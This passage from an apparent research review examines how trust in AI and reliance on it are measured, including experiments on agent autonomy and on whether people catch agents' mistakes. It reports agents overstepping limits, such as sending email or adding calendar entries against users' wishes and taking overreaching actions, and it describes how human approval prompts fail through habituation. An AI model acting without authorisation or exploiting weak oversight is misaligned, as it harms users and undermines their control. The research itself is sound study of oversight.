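Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, in 2000, before modern AI. Respondents rate 12 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the unfavourable items and then average all 12.

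*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scale works for AI. In the study, 270 Americans read short scenarios about a self-driving car, a medical app or a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. In one version of the phone scenario, the assistant had last recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, and in the other it had recommended a good plan. Average trust in the assistant was 3.4 after the bad recommendation and 5.0 after the good one, and the gaps were similar for the other two systems.

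Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. Together with demographics, general attitudes and the version of the scenario, they accounted for more than 70% of the variation in stated intentions. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because respondents rated intention items such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" straight after rating how reliable and trustworthy the system was, and nobody used a system or stood to lose anything. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and call for tests against actual behaviour.

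A second study varied the assistant's integrity. In the low-integrity version, the assistant put sponsored plans at the top of its list without disclosing the sponsorship, and trust fell again. But the customer in that version also paid too much, so trust may have fallen because people disapproved of the sponsorship, were disappointed with the plan, or both. Distinguishing competence trust from alignment trust would require a third version, in which the customer discovers the sponsorship but is happy with the plan.

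Twelve items are too many to give someone every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues picked the three that performed best statistically. Respondents rate how confident they are in the system, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, scores on this short form varied with the same scenarios and predicted intentions about as well as scores on the full scale.

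The short form is also better suited to studies over time because it omits one of the original 12 items, "I am familiar with the system". Familiarity grows with use, whether or not trust does. A user whose rating of that item rose from 1 to 7 would gain half a point on the 12-item average without trusting the system any more. However, the short form also omits every item about deception, wariness and integrity.

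Those omissions matter if distrust is more than low trust. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on the 12 items. A single trust score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups of items but cautioned that the split may arise only because one group has negative wording. They still consider the 12 items fit to measure trust as a whole.

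Psychologists may not settle the nature of distrust for some time, but researchers can report separate scores for trust and distrust with no extra work. The manager whose assistant sent an email unasked might rate the favourable items at 6, because it writes well, and the unfavourable ones at 5, because she now worries about what it will do. Her combined score would be 4.75, which looks like mild trust and hides both opinions. A newer questionnaire on AI-generated health advice, from Kopka and four co-authors (2025), is designed to measure trust and distrust separately.

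### Scales that divide trust into parts

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has five subscales: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Each contains four items of one to three words, and respondents rate how well each item describes a robot, an AI system or a person. They can also answer "Does Not Fit" if an item doesn't apply to what they are rating. Malle and Ullman arrived at the five subscales by asking 92 people to sort 41 words related to trust into as many groups as they liked. Most people made at least four groups, and the labels they chose closely matched the subscales.

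People seem to make finer distinctions when they sort words than when they judge a particular robot. Ratings on the five subscales tend to move together, and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors, performance and morality. The subscales can still be informative. In one study Malle and Ullman describe, news about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence ratings more than its other ratings. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that sorting words online is a weak basis for a measure meant for real encounters with robots, and that 76.5% of one validation sample were non-Hispanic white. The division is attractive for agents anyway, because a user may well think an agent is competent without thinking it is honest about what it did.

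The Human-Computer Trust Scale has nine items on competence, benevolence, perceived risk and structural assurance, which is the belief that laws and other safeguards protect the user. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5. To compute the score, the researcher subtracts each risk rating from 6, so that high risk counts as low trust, then averages all nine ratings.

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranges for interpreting that score: 2.30 or less would mean undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 adequate trust, and 3.61 or more overtrust. The ranges come from 938 people who watched a short video about police facial recognition or payment by face, filled in the scale, and then described their trust in words from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The top range therefore starts roughly where people say they trust a system completely. Whether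 they trust it too much depends on how good the system is, which neither the scale nor the videos established. A score of 3.8 may be reasonable for a payment system that almost never fails. The paper presents the ranges as a starting point and warns against generalising from two similar technologies.

| Scale | Format | Sample item | What researchers compared the scores with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | 12 items, rated 1 to 7 | "I am wary of the system" | Scenarios with good and bad systems; stated intentions to use them |
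| Its short form | 3 items, rated 1 to 7 | "I am confident in the AI assistant" | The same |
| Trust-In-LLMs Index | 6 items, rated 1 to 5 | "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" | Personality, mental flexibility and distress; users against non-users |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 20 words or short phrases in 5 subscales | "principled" (from the first version) | How people sort words; changes in ratings after news about a robot or person |
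| Human-Computer Trust Scale | 9 items, rated 1 to 5 | "It is risky to interact with" the system | The respondent's own description of their trust |

None of the comparisons in the table involved observing whether people relied on a working system, though this is feasible. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of questionnaires and tests for users of generative AI, describes a critical thinking scale whose developers ran such a check. People who reported more careful habits were more accurate when they judged factual claims with the help of a GPT-based tool.

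### Measuring reliance on advice

Most behavioural measures come from experiments in which a person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. When the decision is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a manager thinks a project will take 20 days, an AI system estimates 30, and she settles on 26. She has moved 6 of the 10 days toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.6. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it does not depend on whether the advice was good.

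Economists prefer to measure trust with money at stake. In a trust game, a player receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter usually triples whatever the player sends, and the partner then decides how much to return.

Share sent = amount sent ÷ amount the player started with

A player who sends $6 of their $10 has a share of 0.6. If the partner returns $8 of the resulting $18, the player finishes with $12; if the partner returns nothing, the player finishes with $4. The player is vulnerable to the partner's choice, unlike someone filling in a questionnaire. But the amount sent also depends on how much the player likes to gamble and, with a human partner, on generosity. Researchers have used the game to compare trust in AI between countries.

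Neither measure separates good reliance from bad. To do that, researchers need decisions with a right answer. For example, suppose two clerks each review 100 invoices with an AI system that is right 80 times. For each invoice, the clerk decides whether to pay it, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. The numbers are invented, but the labels come from published experiments, as reported in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

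| First decision → advice → final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | 50 | 50 |
| wrong → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 18 | 23 |
| wrong → right → wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | 12 | 7 |
| right → wrong → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 4 | 9 |
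| right → wrong → wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | 6 | 1 |
| wrong → wrong → wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | 10 | 10 |

The traditional view of reliance is based only on whether a person ended up following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is based only on cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, because only then did the person have to choose between them. Its first measure, relative AI reliance, is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct advice. Its second, relative self-reliance, is how often people who were right at first kept their decision when the AI's advice was wrong.

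| Measure | Formula | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 84/100 = 84% | 84/100 = 84% |
| Switching | switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 24/40 = 60% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Overreliance rate | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 16/20 = 80% | 11/20 = 55% |
| Underreliance rate | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 12/80 = 15% | 7/80 = 9% |
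| Relative AI reliance | correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) | 18/30 = 60% | 23/30 = 77% |
| Relative self-reliance | correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) | 4/10 = 40% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Final accuracy | right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 72/100 = 72% | 82/100 = 82% |

The clerks agree with the AI equally often and switch to its answer equally often, so those figures alone would not distinguish them. But clerk A switches in 60% of disagreements whether the AI is right or wrong. Her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to 100%, as they do when a person cannot tell good advice from bad. Clerk B's add up to 167% because she mostly switches when she should. She is also the only clerk who is more accurate than the AI, which is right 80% of the time.

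Published rates need careful reading because researchers define them differently. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of times a person changed a right first decision to a wrong one on the AI's advice, divided by all initial disagreements. By that formula, clerk A's rate is 6/40, or 15%, instead of 80%. The lower figure leaves out the ten invoices on which she and the AI made the same mistake, where the advice may have changed nothing. Small samples also make rates less reliable. Each clerk's first decision was right and the AI's advice wrong on only ten invoices, so a single different decision would move relative self-reliance by ten percentage points.

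### Why trust scores do not reveal appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments on appropriate reliance published since 2018. Of 729 results, they kept 22 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took the traditional view and ten the appropriateness view. The other two took what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, which classifies the AI's influence on the final decision as beneficial or detrimental. The field still lacks a common vocabulary. Under the dominance view, for instance, switching from a wrong decision to correct advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

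Their main argument is that trust is a general impression of a system, whereas appropriate reliance depends on what a person does in each case. Clerks A and B might both rate the AI at 5 out of 7, but their ratings would not show which of them catches its mistakes. A user may trust a system because it tends to agree with her, including when both are wrong. Another may have little trust in a system but use it because she has no practical alternative.

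The argument is conceptual, and Raees and Papangelis did not pool correlations between trust and reliance to support it. Most of the 22 experiments also differ somewhat from everyday use, since 20 recruited lay people or online crowd workers and seven used simulated AI. Still, the logic holds however strong the correlation is. Trust scores might predict how often people rely on a system overall, which several of the theories are about, without predicting whether they rely on it at the right moments.

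In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) found people who said their reliance on AI did not match their trust in it. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students said they trusted teaching assistants more but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it a great deal because it was always available and did not judge them. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews can't establish how common this is, and the students' reliance was self-reported. But their reasons for using AI had nothing to do with trust, so trust alone can't explain their reliance.

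### From advice to delegation

The formulas for measuring reliance on advice don't work well for agents. People who delegate a task usually don't make their own decision first, so researchers can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. Asking people for an initial decision would defeat the point of delegating and might make them think harder than they normally would. Researchers can still calculate overreliance and underreliance rates if they know which of the agent's actions were right. But a report or an email is seldom simply right or wrong, and an action has to be authorised as well as correct. Raees and Papangelis note that research on generative AI has barely begun to deal with outputs that have no fixed correct answer.

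*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured both trust and willingness to delegate. Its 56 participants each watched seven short videos of everyday activities. After each video, they answered a question about the order of events, saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then chose whether, if they needed a summary of a similar video, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result independently, or delegate the task fully. This produced 392 pairs of ratings and choices.

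| Choice for a similar task | Trust 0 | Trust 1 | Trust 2 | Trust 3 | Trust 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the AI's help | 2 | 30 | 56 | 26 | 0 | 114 (29.1%) |
| Use it and verify | 0 | 20 | 64 | 109 | 37 | 230 (58.7%) |
| Delegate fully | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 27 | 48 (12.2%) |

Trust strongly predicted the choice. When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (odds ratio 14.97, 95% confidence interval 7.14 to 31.37). Multiplying the odds by 15 would raise a 10% probability of a stronger choice to about 62%, for example. The comparison is between the same person's answers on different videos, so the result does not merely reflect some people being more trusting than others.

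Most participants who trusted the system still wanted to check its work. Verification was the most common choice overall. At the highest trust rating, participants chose verification 37 times out of 64 and full delegation 27 times. If the study had offered only "accept" and "reject", those 37 choices would probably have looked like complete reliance. At trust ratings of 2 or lower, participants chose full delegation only three times. This is compatible with Pal and colleagues' study, in which at least one student used AI heavily despite distrusting it but also spoke of checking it privately. People may often use a system they distrust but be unwilling to leave it unsupervised.

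Willingness to delegate also rose with each video, by a factor of about 1.2 in the odds, while trust showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because participants might have been learning, getting used to the system or getting tired. If the result holds up, people can hand over more work without trusting the system more.

The study has considerable limits. The 56 participants came from one technical university in Milan, and 45 of them studied computer science and engineering. They stated intentions about a future task and never delegated anything. Checking takes time in real work but took none here, so 58.7% may well overstate how often such people would verify. They also made their choice immediately after rating their trust, which may have encouraged them to keep the two answers consistent and so inflated the odds ratio.

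The groups were also small and uneven, with between 3 and 11 people in each version of the study. Nearly half of the participants saw only answers from the benchmark's answer key, presented as the AI's. Such small groups make estimates imprecise. Participants who saw an editable diagram of the events alongside the answer appeared far more willing to delegate, but the odds ratio of 81 had a confidence interval of 21 to 313. Chiatti and colleagues regard measuring intentions to delegate as a first step and propose to record delegation as it happens.

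Supervising an agent also takes skill, which measures of willingness don't capture. Verí lists what a competent supervisor has to do, such as granting an agent only the permissions a task needs, noticing when new evidence has made an approved plan obsolete, and distinguishing an agent's claim that it has finished from evidence that it has. In a review covering 24 empirical publications, Verí found no validated test of an individual's ability to do everything on the list.

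Asking users how skilled they are is unlikely to fill the gap. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI with their scores on an objective test, and found a correlation of 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Still, it suggests that to find out whether users can supervise an agent, researchers should give them one that makes mistakes and record what they do.

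## Experiments that give the AI more autonomy

Several recent experiments on AI agents are relevant to the prediction that more autonomy lowers trust unless the user keeps control. In most, researchers built versions of an agent that differed in how much they did alone, then asked people how much they trusted the agent.

### Asking first or going ahead

*The autonomy equation* (Geninatti Cossatin, Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a platform for routine office work, with 230 people from a range of professions. The manual version had no AI automation. The medium-autonomy version asked for confirmation before it acted, and the high-autonomy version acted on its own initiative in low-stakes tasks. Participants trusted both AI versions as much as the manual one, or slightly more.

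That result does not isolate the effect of autonomy, because the AI versions also worked better. Over 82% of the actions completed with them were right, against 65% for the manual version. The high-autonomy version completed 63% of what needed doing, and the manual version 14%. Better performance could have offset any trust lost to autonomy, and an agent that acts alone only when little is at stake gives people little reason to worry. Geninatti Cossatin and colleagues favour the version that asked first because trust in it depended least on a person's desire for control and general tendency to trust, so it may suit a wider range of users.

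But keeping the user involved does not always raise trust. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an agent that wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation, one action at a time. Some of the 248 participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept it. Independently, some could correct or replace each action, while others saw only the result. This gave four groups of about 60 people, ranging from full automation to user control at both stages. Everyone did six tasks, three that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair) and three they had rated as less risky (setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

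The four groups' scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Involvement increased the participants' workload and lowered their confidence in the stage they had worked on. It did not improve calibration, which He and colleagues measured by asking participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. A "yes" to a flawless plan or a "no" to a flawed one counted as calibrated. Every group averaged 50% or 51% calibrated answers. Half of the agent's original plans were flawed, so a person who accepted all of them unedited would have scored 50%.

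Controlling the agent in this experiment was laborious, and people sometimes did it badly. The agent's original plan for the alarm scored 5 out of 5 for quality, but people's edits lowered the average to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models, and only about half of the tasks ended correctly. All three riskier tasks began with flawed plans and all three less risky ones with good plans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

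The timing of control may matter more than the amount. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, asked 450 people for real personal details, including some that they did not want others to know. An agent then spoke for each person in a text chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. Depending on the condition, it could use all of the details, only the non-sensitive ones, or none. It also had one of three levels of autonomy:

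- With no autonomy, it needed the participant's approval for every message.
- With risk-contingent autonomy, it sent messages by itself but asked for approval when a second AI model detected sensitive information.
- With full autonomy, it sent everything while the participant watched and could not intervene.

Each of the nine combinations had about 50 participants. Participants trusted the risk-contingent agent more than the one that needed approval for everything (coefficient 0.49) and had fewer privacy concerns about it. Trust did not differ significantly between full autonomy and no autonomy, even though participants could not stop the fully autonomous agent from revealing something private.

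People also felt more in control with the risk-contingent agent than when they approved every message, although they controlled fewer messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain in trust to this feeling. The evidence for this is weaker than the experimental comparison, because participants rated control and trust in the same survey and either rating could have influenced the other. The warning about sensitive information was the same at every level of autonomy, so it can't explain the difference alone, but it may have been easier to notice when it was the only interruption. Participants with the risk-contingent agent were also somewhat more likely to recognise a leak (68%) than those who approved everything (62%) or nothing (58%).

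The agent's access to information had a larger effect than who approved its messages. Restricting it to non-sensitive details raised trust by 0.88 compared with giving it all the details. Handing back control depends on detecting the risk, and the detector caught only 84% of the disclosures. Participants who experienced a missed warning reported lower trust (by 0.58), though chance events in the chat, rather than random assignment, determined which participants experienced one.

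### A preview with reasons

A preview tells the user what the agent is about to do but, unlike an approval prompt, doesn't ask for permission. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), a study from the University of Patras and other universities, tested previews in a mock online shop. The analysis covered 72 people, who each completed three short shopping tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In some tasks, the assistant only recommended products. In others, it also filled the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping, and participants could undo or edit these actions. About half of the participants saw brief statements of what the assistant was doing, and the rest also saw a preview and a short reason.

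When the assistant gave brief statements, people rated their trust 0.35 points lower on a five-point scale if it acted than if it only recommended, and they felt 0.61 points less in control. When it gave previews and reasons, they rated their trust about 0.6 points higher if it acted, and their feeling of control was almost unchanged. Both versions had the undo and edit functions, so the explanation changed how much control people felt they had without giving them more.

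Unease was harder to reduce. It rose by 0.75 points when the assistant acted, and previews lowered unease overall but did not reliably reduce this increase. People may understand exactly what an assistant is doing and still dislike having it done for them.

Previews did not reliably change the odds that people overrode the assistant either (odds ratio 0.92, p = 0.84). They did help people check faster, with participants looking at the updated cart or controls about a third of a second sooner after the assistant acted. Letting the assistant act saved about 26 seconds on a task of roughly three minutes, but tripled the odds that a participant would reverse at least one of its choices (odds ratio 3.03, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 6.88). Some of that increase is probably because a person can ignore a bad recommendation but has to remove a bad product from the cart.

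More trust with the same number of corrections could be a good result if the corrections were necessary. The analysis did not distinguish people who fixed a mistake from people who changed their minds, so it can't show whether previews improved reliance. The exact effect sizes may also be unreliable, because the paper gives an average of 5.18 for perceived transparency on a scale that ends at 5, which points to an error in the scoring or the reporting.

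### Sending an email without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) came close to re-creating the manager's April email. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, send messages and execute commands. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The tasks used mock documents and a test email account.

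The students first had the agent find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, then draft and send an email asking a professor for clarification. Next it compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, five of which appear here.

| Task, with stakes as the researchers classed them | Success | Trust | Supervision needed | Wish for approval first | Wish to verify |
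|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline (low) | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Draft and send an email (moderate) | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internships (moderate) | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a schedule (low) | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check a submission (high) | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Trust was lowest for the email, and significantly lower than for every task except the schedule. The wish to give approval was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task. Ratings of how much supervision the agent needed did not differ significantly between tasks. The students seem to have wanted a say at one particular moment, without having to watch the agent throughout.

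The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing it to the students first. When asked what was most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned this, and 18 wanted a preview. Several thought the email was fine. One said that the agent "did a good job with the information provided" but that sending without a second look might be risky. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation.

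"Without authorisation" could mislead here, because the task was to draft and send an email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should review it first. The manager's complaint was different, because she had never asked for her email to be sent. The students had authorised the task but still expected a separate decision about whether to send the email. An agent can follow the exact wording of a request and still fail to meet that expectation.

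The regret extended beyond the email. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, although the schedule was useful and they could easily delete the file. By the end, 14 of the 20 students considered OpenClaw more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 considered it riskier. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

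The email also had the lowest success rating, so some students may have given it a low trust rating because they thought it was a worse piece of work. The study measured each attitude with a single question, so the averages from 20 people are noisy. The researchers didn't ask about regret but inferred it from written comments. They had also asked specifically about confusing or risky aspects, which invites complaints. Because the agent never asked before sending, the study has no comparison group to show how much an approval prompt would have helped.

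Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or novelty could explain differences between them. But the fixed order also provides some evidence about whether distrust spreads from one task to the next. Trust averaged 3.90 before the email, 3.10 for the email and 3.95 for the internship comparison immediately afterwards. If trust attached to the agent as a whole, some of the drop should have carried over to the comparison. The students appear to have lost trust in the agent to send email while still trusting it to give advice, although asking for a new rating after every task may have encouraged them to judge each task separately.

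### Correct work that ignores the user's wishes

The quality of the email may have affected that result. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) held quality constant while studying agents that start work without being asked. Their 30 participants, mostly students and nearly all experienced with AI agents, read four simulated logs, each covering a user's week with an agent. The agent's work was always correct, and only its willingness to act on its own varied.

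In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always ask for confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent proposes a session, waits for approval and adds it. On day 4 it adds another without asking, even though the user repeated the instruction the day before. The session fits the calendar, and the user can delete it at any time. Participants imagined themselves as the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

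Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent went against the user's wishes after respecting them, and rose by 1.27 points when it respected them again after a violation. In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71). These averages come from only some of the 30 participants, because each person read just one log with mixed behaviour.

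Asking too often also reduced trust. In some logs, the agent kept requesting permission from a user who wanted it to go ahead. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice." Participants were more forgiving of unnecessary questions than of unwanted actions, though. Oh and colleagues also had them choose between an agent that completed the work but ignored the user's preference about approval and one that followed the preference but left something out. Participants picked the agent that followed the preference 68% of the time when the user had required approval, but only 15% of the time when the user had fully delegated the task.

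Theories that base trust on performance alone can't easily explain these results. The agent lost trust even though it succeeded at every task, so a model of trust has to treat disregarding an instruction as a kind of failure. In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of process rather than performance.

The size of the drop is less certain. The experiment may have exaggerated it, because the logs made the user's preference impossible to miss and the survey page reminded participants of their previous trust rating before they gave a new one. A real user might not remember what she told the agent on Monday, or might be pleased to find the session already booked.

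### Autonomy or lost control

Autonomy by itself does not explain when trust fell in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues' participants had about as much trust in an agent they could not stop as in one that needed their approval for every message. In *The autonomy equation*, participants trusted the high-autonomy version no less than the manual one. But trust in an agent fell considerably when it added one calendar entry that the user had asked to see first.

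Pochampally and colleagues argue that irreversibility matters more than high stakes, at least when combined with effects that other people can see. They point out that students trusted the agent with the high-stakes submission check almost as much as with the low-stakes tasks. But in the submission check the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before acting on it. The email task was the only one in which the agent did something irreversible, and also the only one whose result reached another person. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these causes.

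The other experiments suggest that irreversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of trust. Trust fell in the online shop and in the calendar logs, where users could undo everything. In the group chat, the fully autonomous agent sent messages that could not really be taken back, since the others had already seen them, but trust was not significantly lower than when every message needed approval. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues told participants beforehand exactly what the agent would do alone and had them confirm that they understood, whereas the students using OpenClaw had no clear signal that the email was about to be sent.

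People may lose trust when an agent takes a step they expected to decide on themselves, which would fit all of these results. Irreversible actions would then matter because people more often expect a say in them. This explanation comes from comparing studies that used different agents and questionnaires, and none of them tested it directly. A direct test would separately vary whether the agent asks before sending a message, whether the user can unsend it, and whether the user knows in advance what the agent will do.

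Such a test would need a careful definition of "reversible". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes grading an agent's actions by whether the user can restore the earlier state exactly, compensate for the change, recover with difficulty or do nothing about it. An action belongs in the first group only if the system has saved the earlier state, the user has the authority to restore it, and restoring it would not destroy later work, so an undo command alone is not enough. Deleting a calendar entry meets these conditions more easily if nobody else has planned around it.

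The timing of confirmation matters for the same reason. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents usually run a task from start to finish and then let the user inspect the result. That works for a comparison of internships, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

### Short sessions without real stakes

The experiments in which people used an agent themselves mostly lasted about 10 to 45 minutes, and almost nothing in them could hurt the participants. The shop took no payment, the credit card was imaginary, and the professor's email went to a test account. These studies therefore measured trust when participants had little of the vulnerability that defines it. Participants were most vulnerable in the group chat, because the secrets were real, but nobody they knew was there to read them.

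Pochampally and colleagues expect people to object more strongly when the stakes are real, which is plausible for an email to a real professor. But participants in the laboratory also lack the main reason to delegate, which is to save time. A student paid $20 for a 45-minute session loses nothing by approving one email, whereas a manager who sends forty a day may soon resent the prompts or stop reading them. Participants rated their wish to approve emails at 4.65 out of 5 after only one email, so the rating can't be used to predict how many prompts people would tolerate or how carefully they would read the hundredth.

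Short sessions also tend to capture first reactions. An unexpected email surprises a user only the first time, and afterwards she can tell the agent to wait, block it from sending mail, or decide that she likes the arrangement. The simulated logs covered a week, but participants read all four, along with ten other scenarios, in about an hour or less. They could predict how their trust would recover after a violation, but had not experienced the days of ordinary good service that might restore it.

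## Experiments on whether people notice an agent's mistakes

To test whether people would stop an agent from doing something wrong, researchers can plant one wrong or dangerous item in otherwise normal work, without telling the participant, and record whether she lets it through. Because they chose the error, they know what the right response was.

Airport security uses the same method. Many countries require a system that inserts a fake gun or explosive into X-ray images of travellers' bags (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes similar tests for people who supervise agents.

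These experiments need to report both the catch rate, which is the share of planted errors that a person stops, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of error-free items that the person rejects. Both are needed because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless as a supervisor.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that used a planted error to compare human approval in Claude Code with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text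 changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic does not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands in this experiment.

The decline during a session looks like habituation, a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first but 2 seconds after three exposures. People may also ignore a warning they have never seen if it looks like familiar ones, according to *When information security depends on font size*. A request to approve a dangerous command is a warning of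 that kind when it appears in the usual approval prompt.

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, which a habit formed over dozens of prompts can't explain. But if three exposures are enough to form a habit, testers may have formed one within minutes or brought one from earlier work. Rarity probably contributed too, since each tester saw only one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

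The early and late figures also come from different people, because each session contained only one planted command. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If it did not, testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful to begin with.

The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had nothing of their own at risk. Under the rule for when a check is worth making, they had little reason to read each prompt closely. Developers might be more careful with a real project, but they might also be less careful when nobody is evaluating them.

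Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the figures in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. According to Willison, an Anthropic employee had said publicly a month earlier that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The company's interest is a good reason to want an outside replication that reports false alarms, though it doesn't make the count of 143 wrong.

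### Actions that go beyond the task

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the 7 overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false alarm rate of about 6%.

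Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, the session had only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them called for a refusal. A participant who has just refused one action is likely to check the next one more carefully.

People may notice an unrequested action and approve it anyway. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post saying that the user was travelling only 21% of the time. Many probably noticed that nobody had asked for the call and thought it was a good idea. Researchers should therefore plant items that no user would want, or ask participants afterwards whether they noticed the item.

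Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

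*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 303 people in which only 8.6% noticed that the agent they were working with was compromised.

### Where checking breaks down

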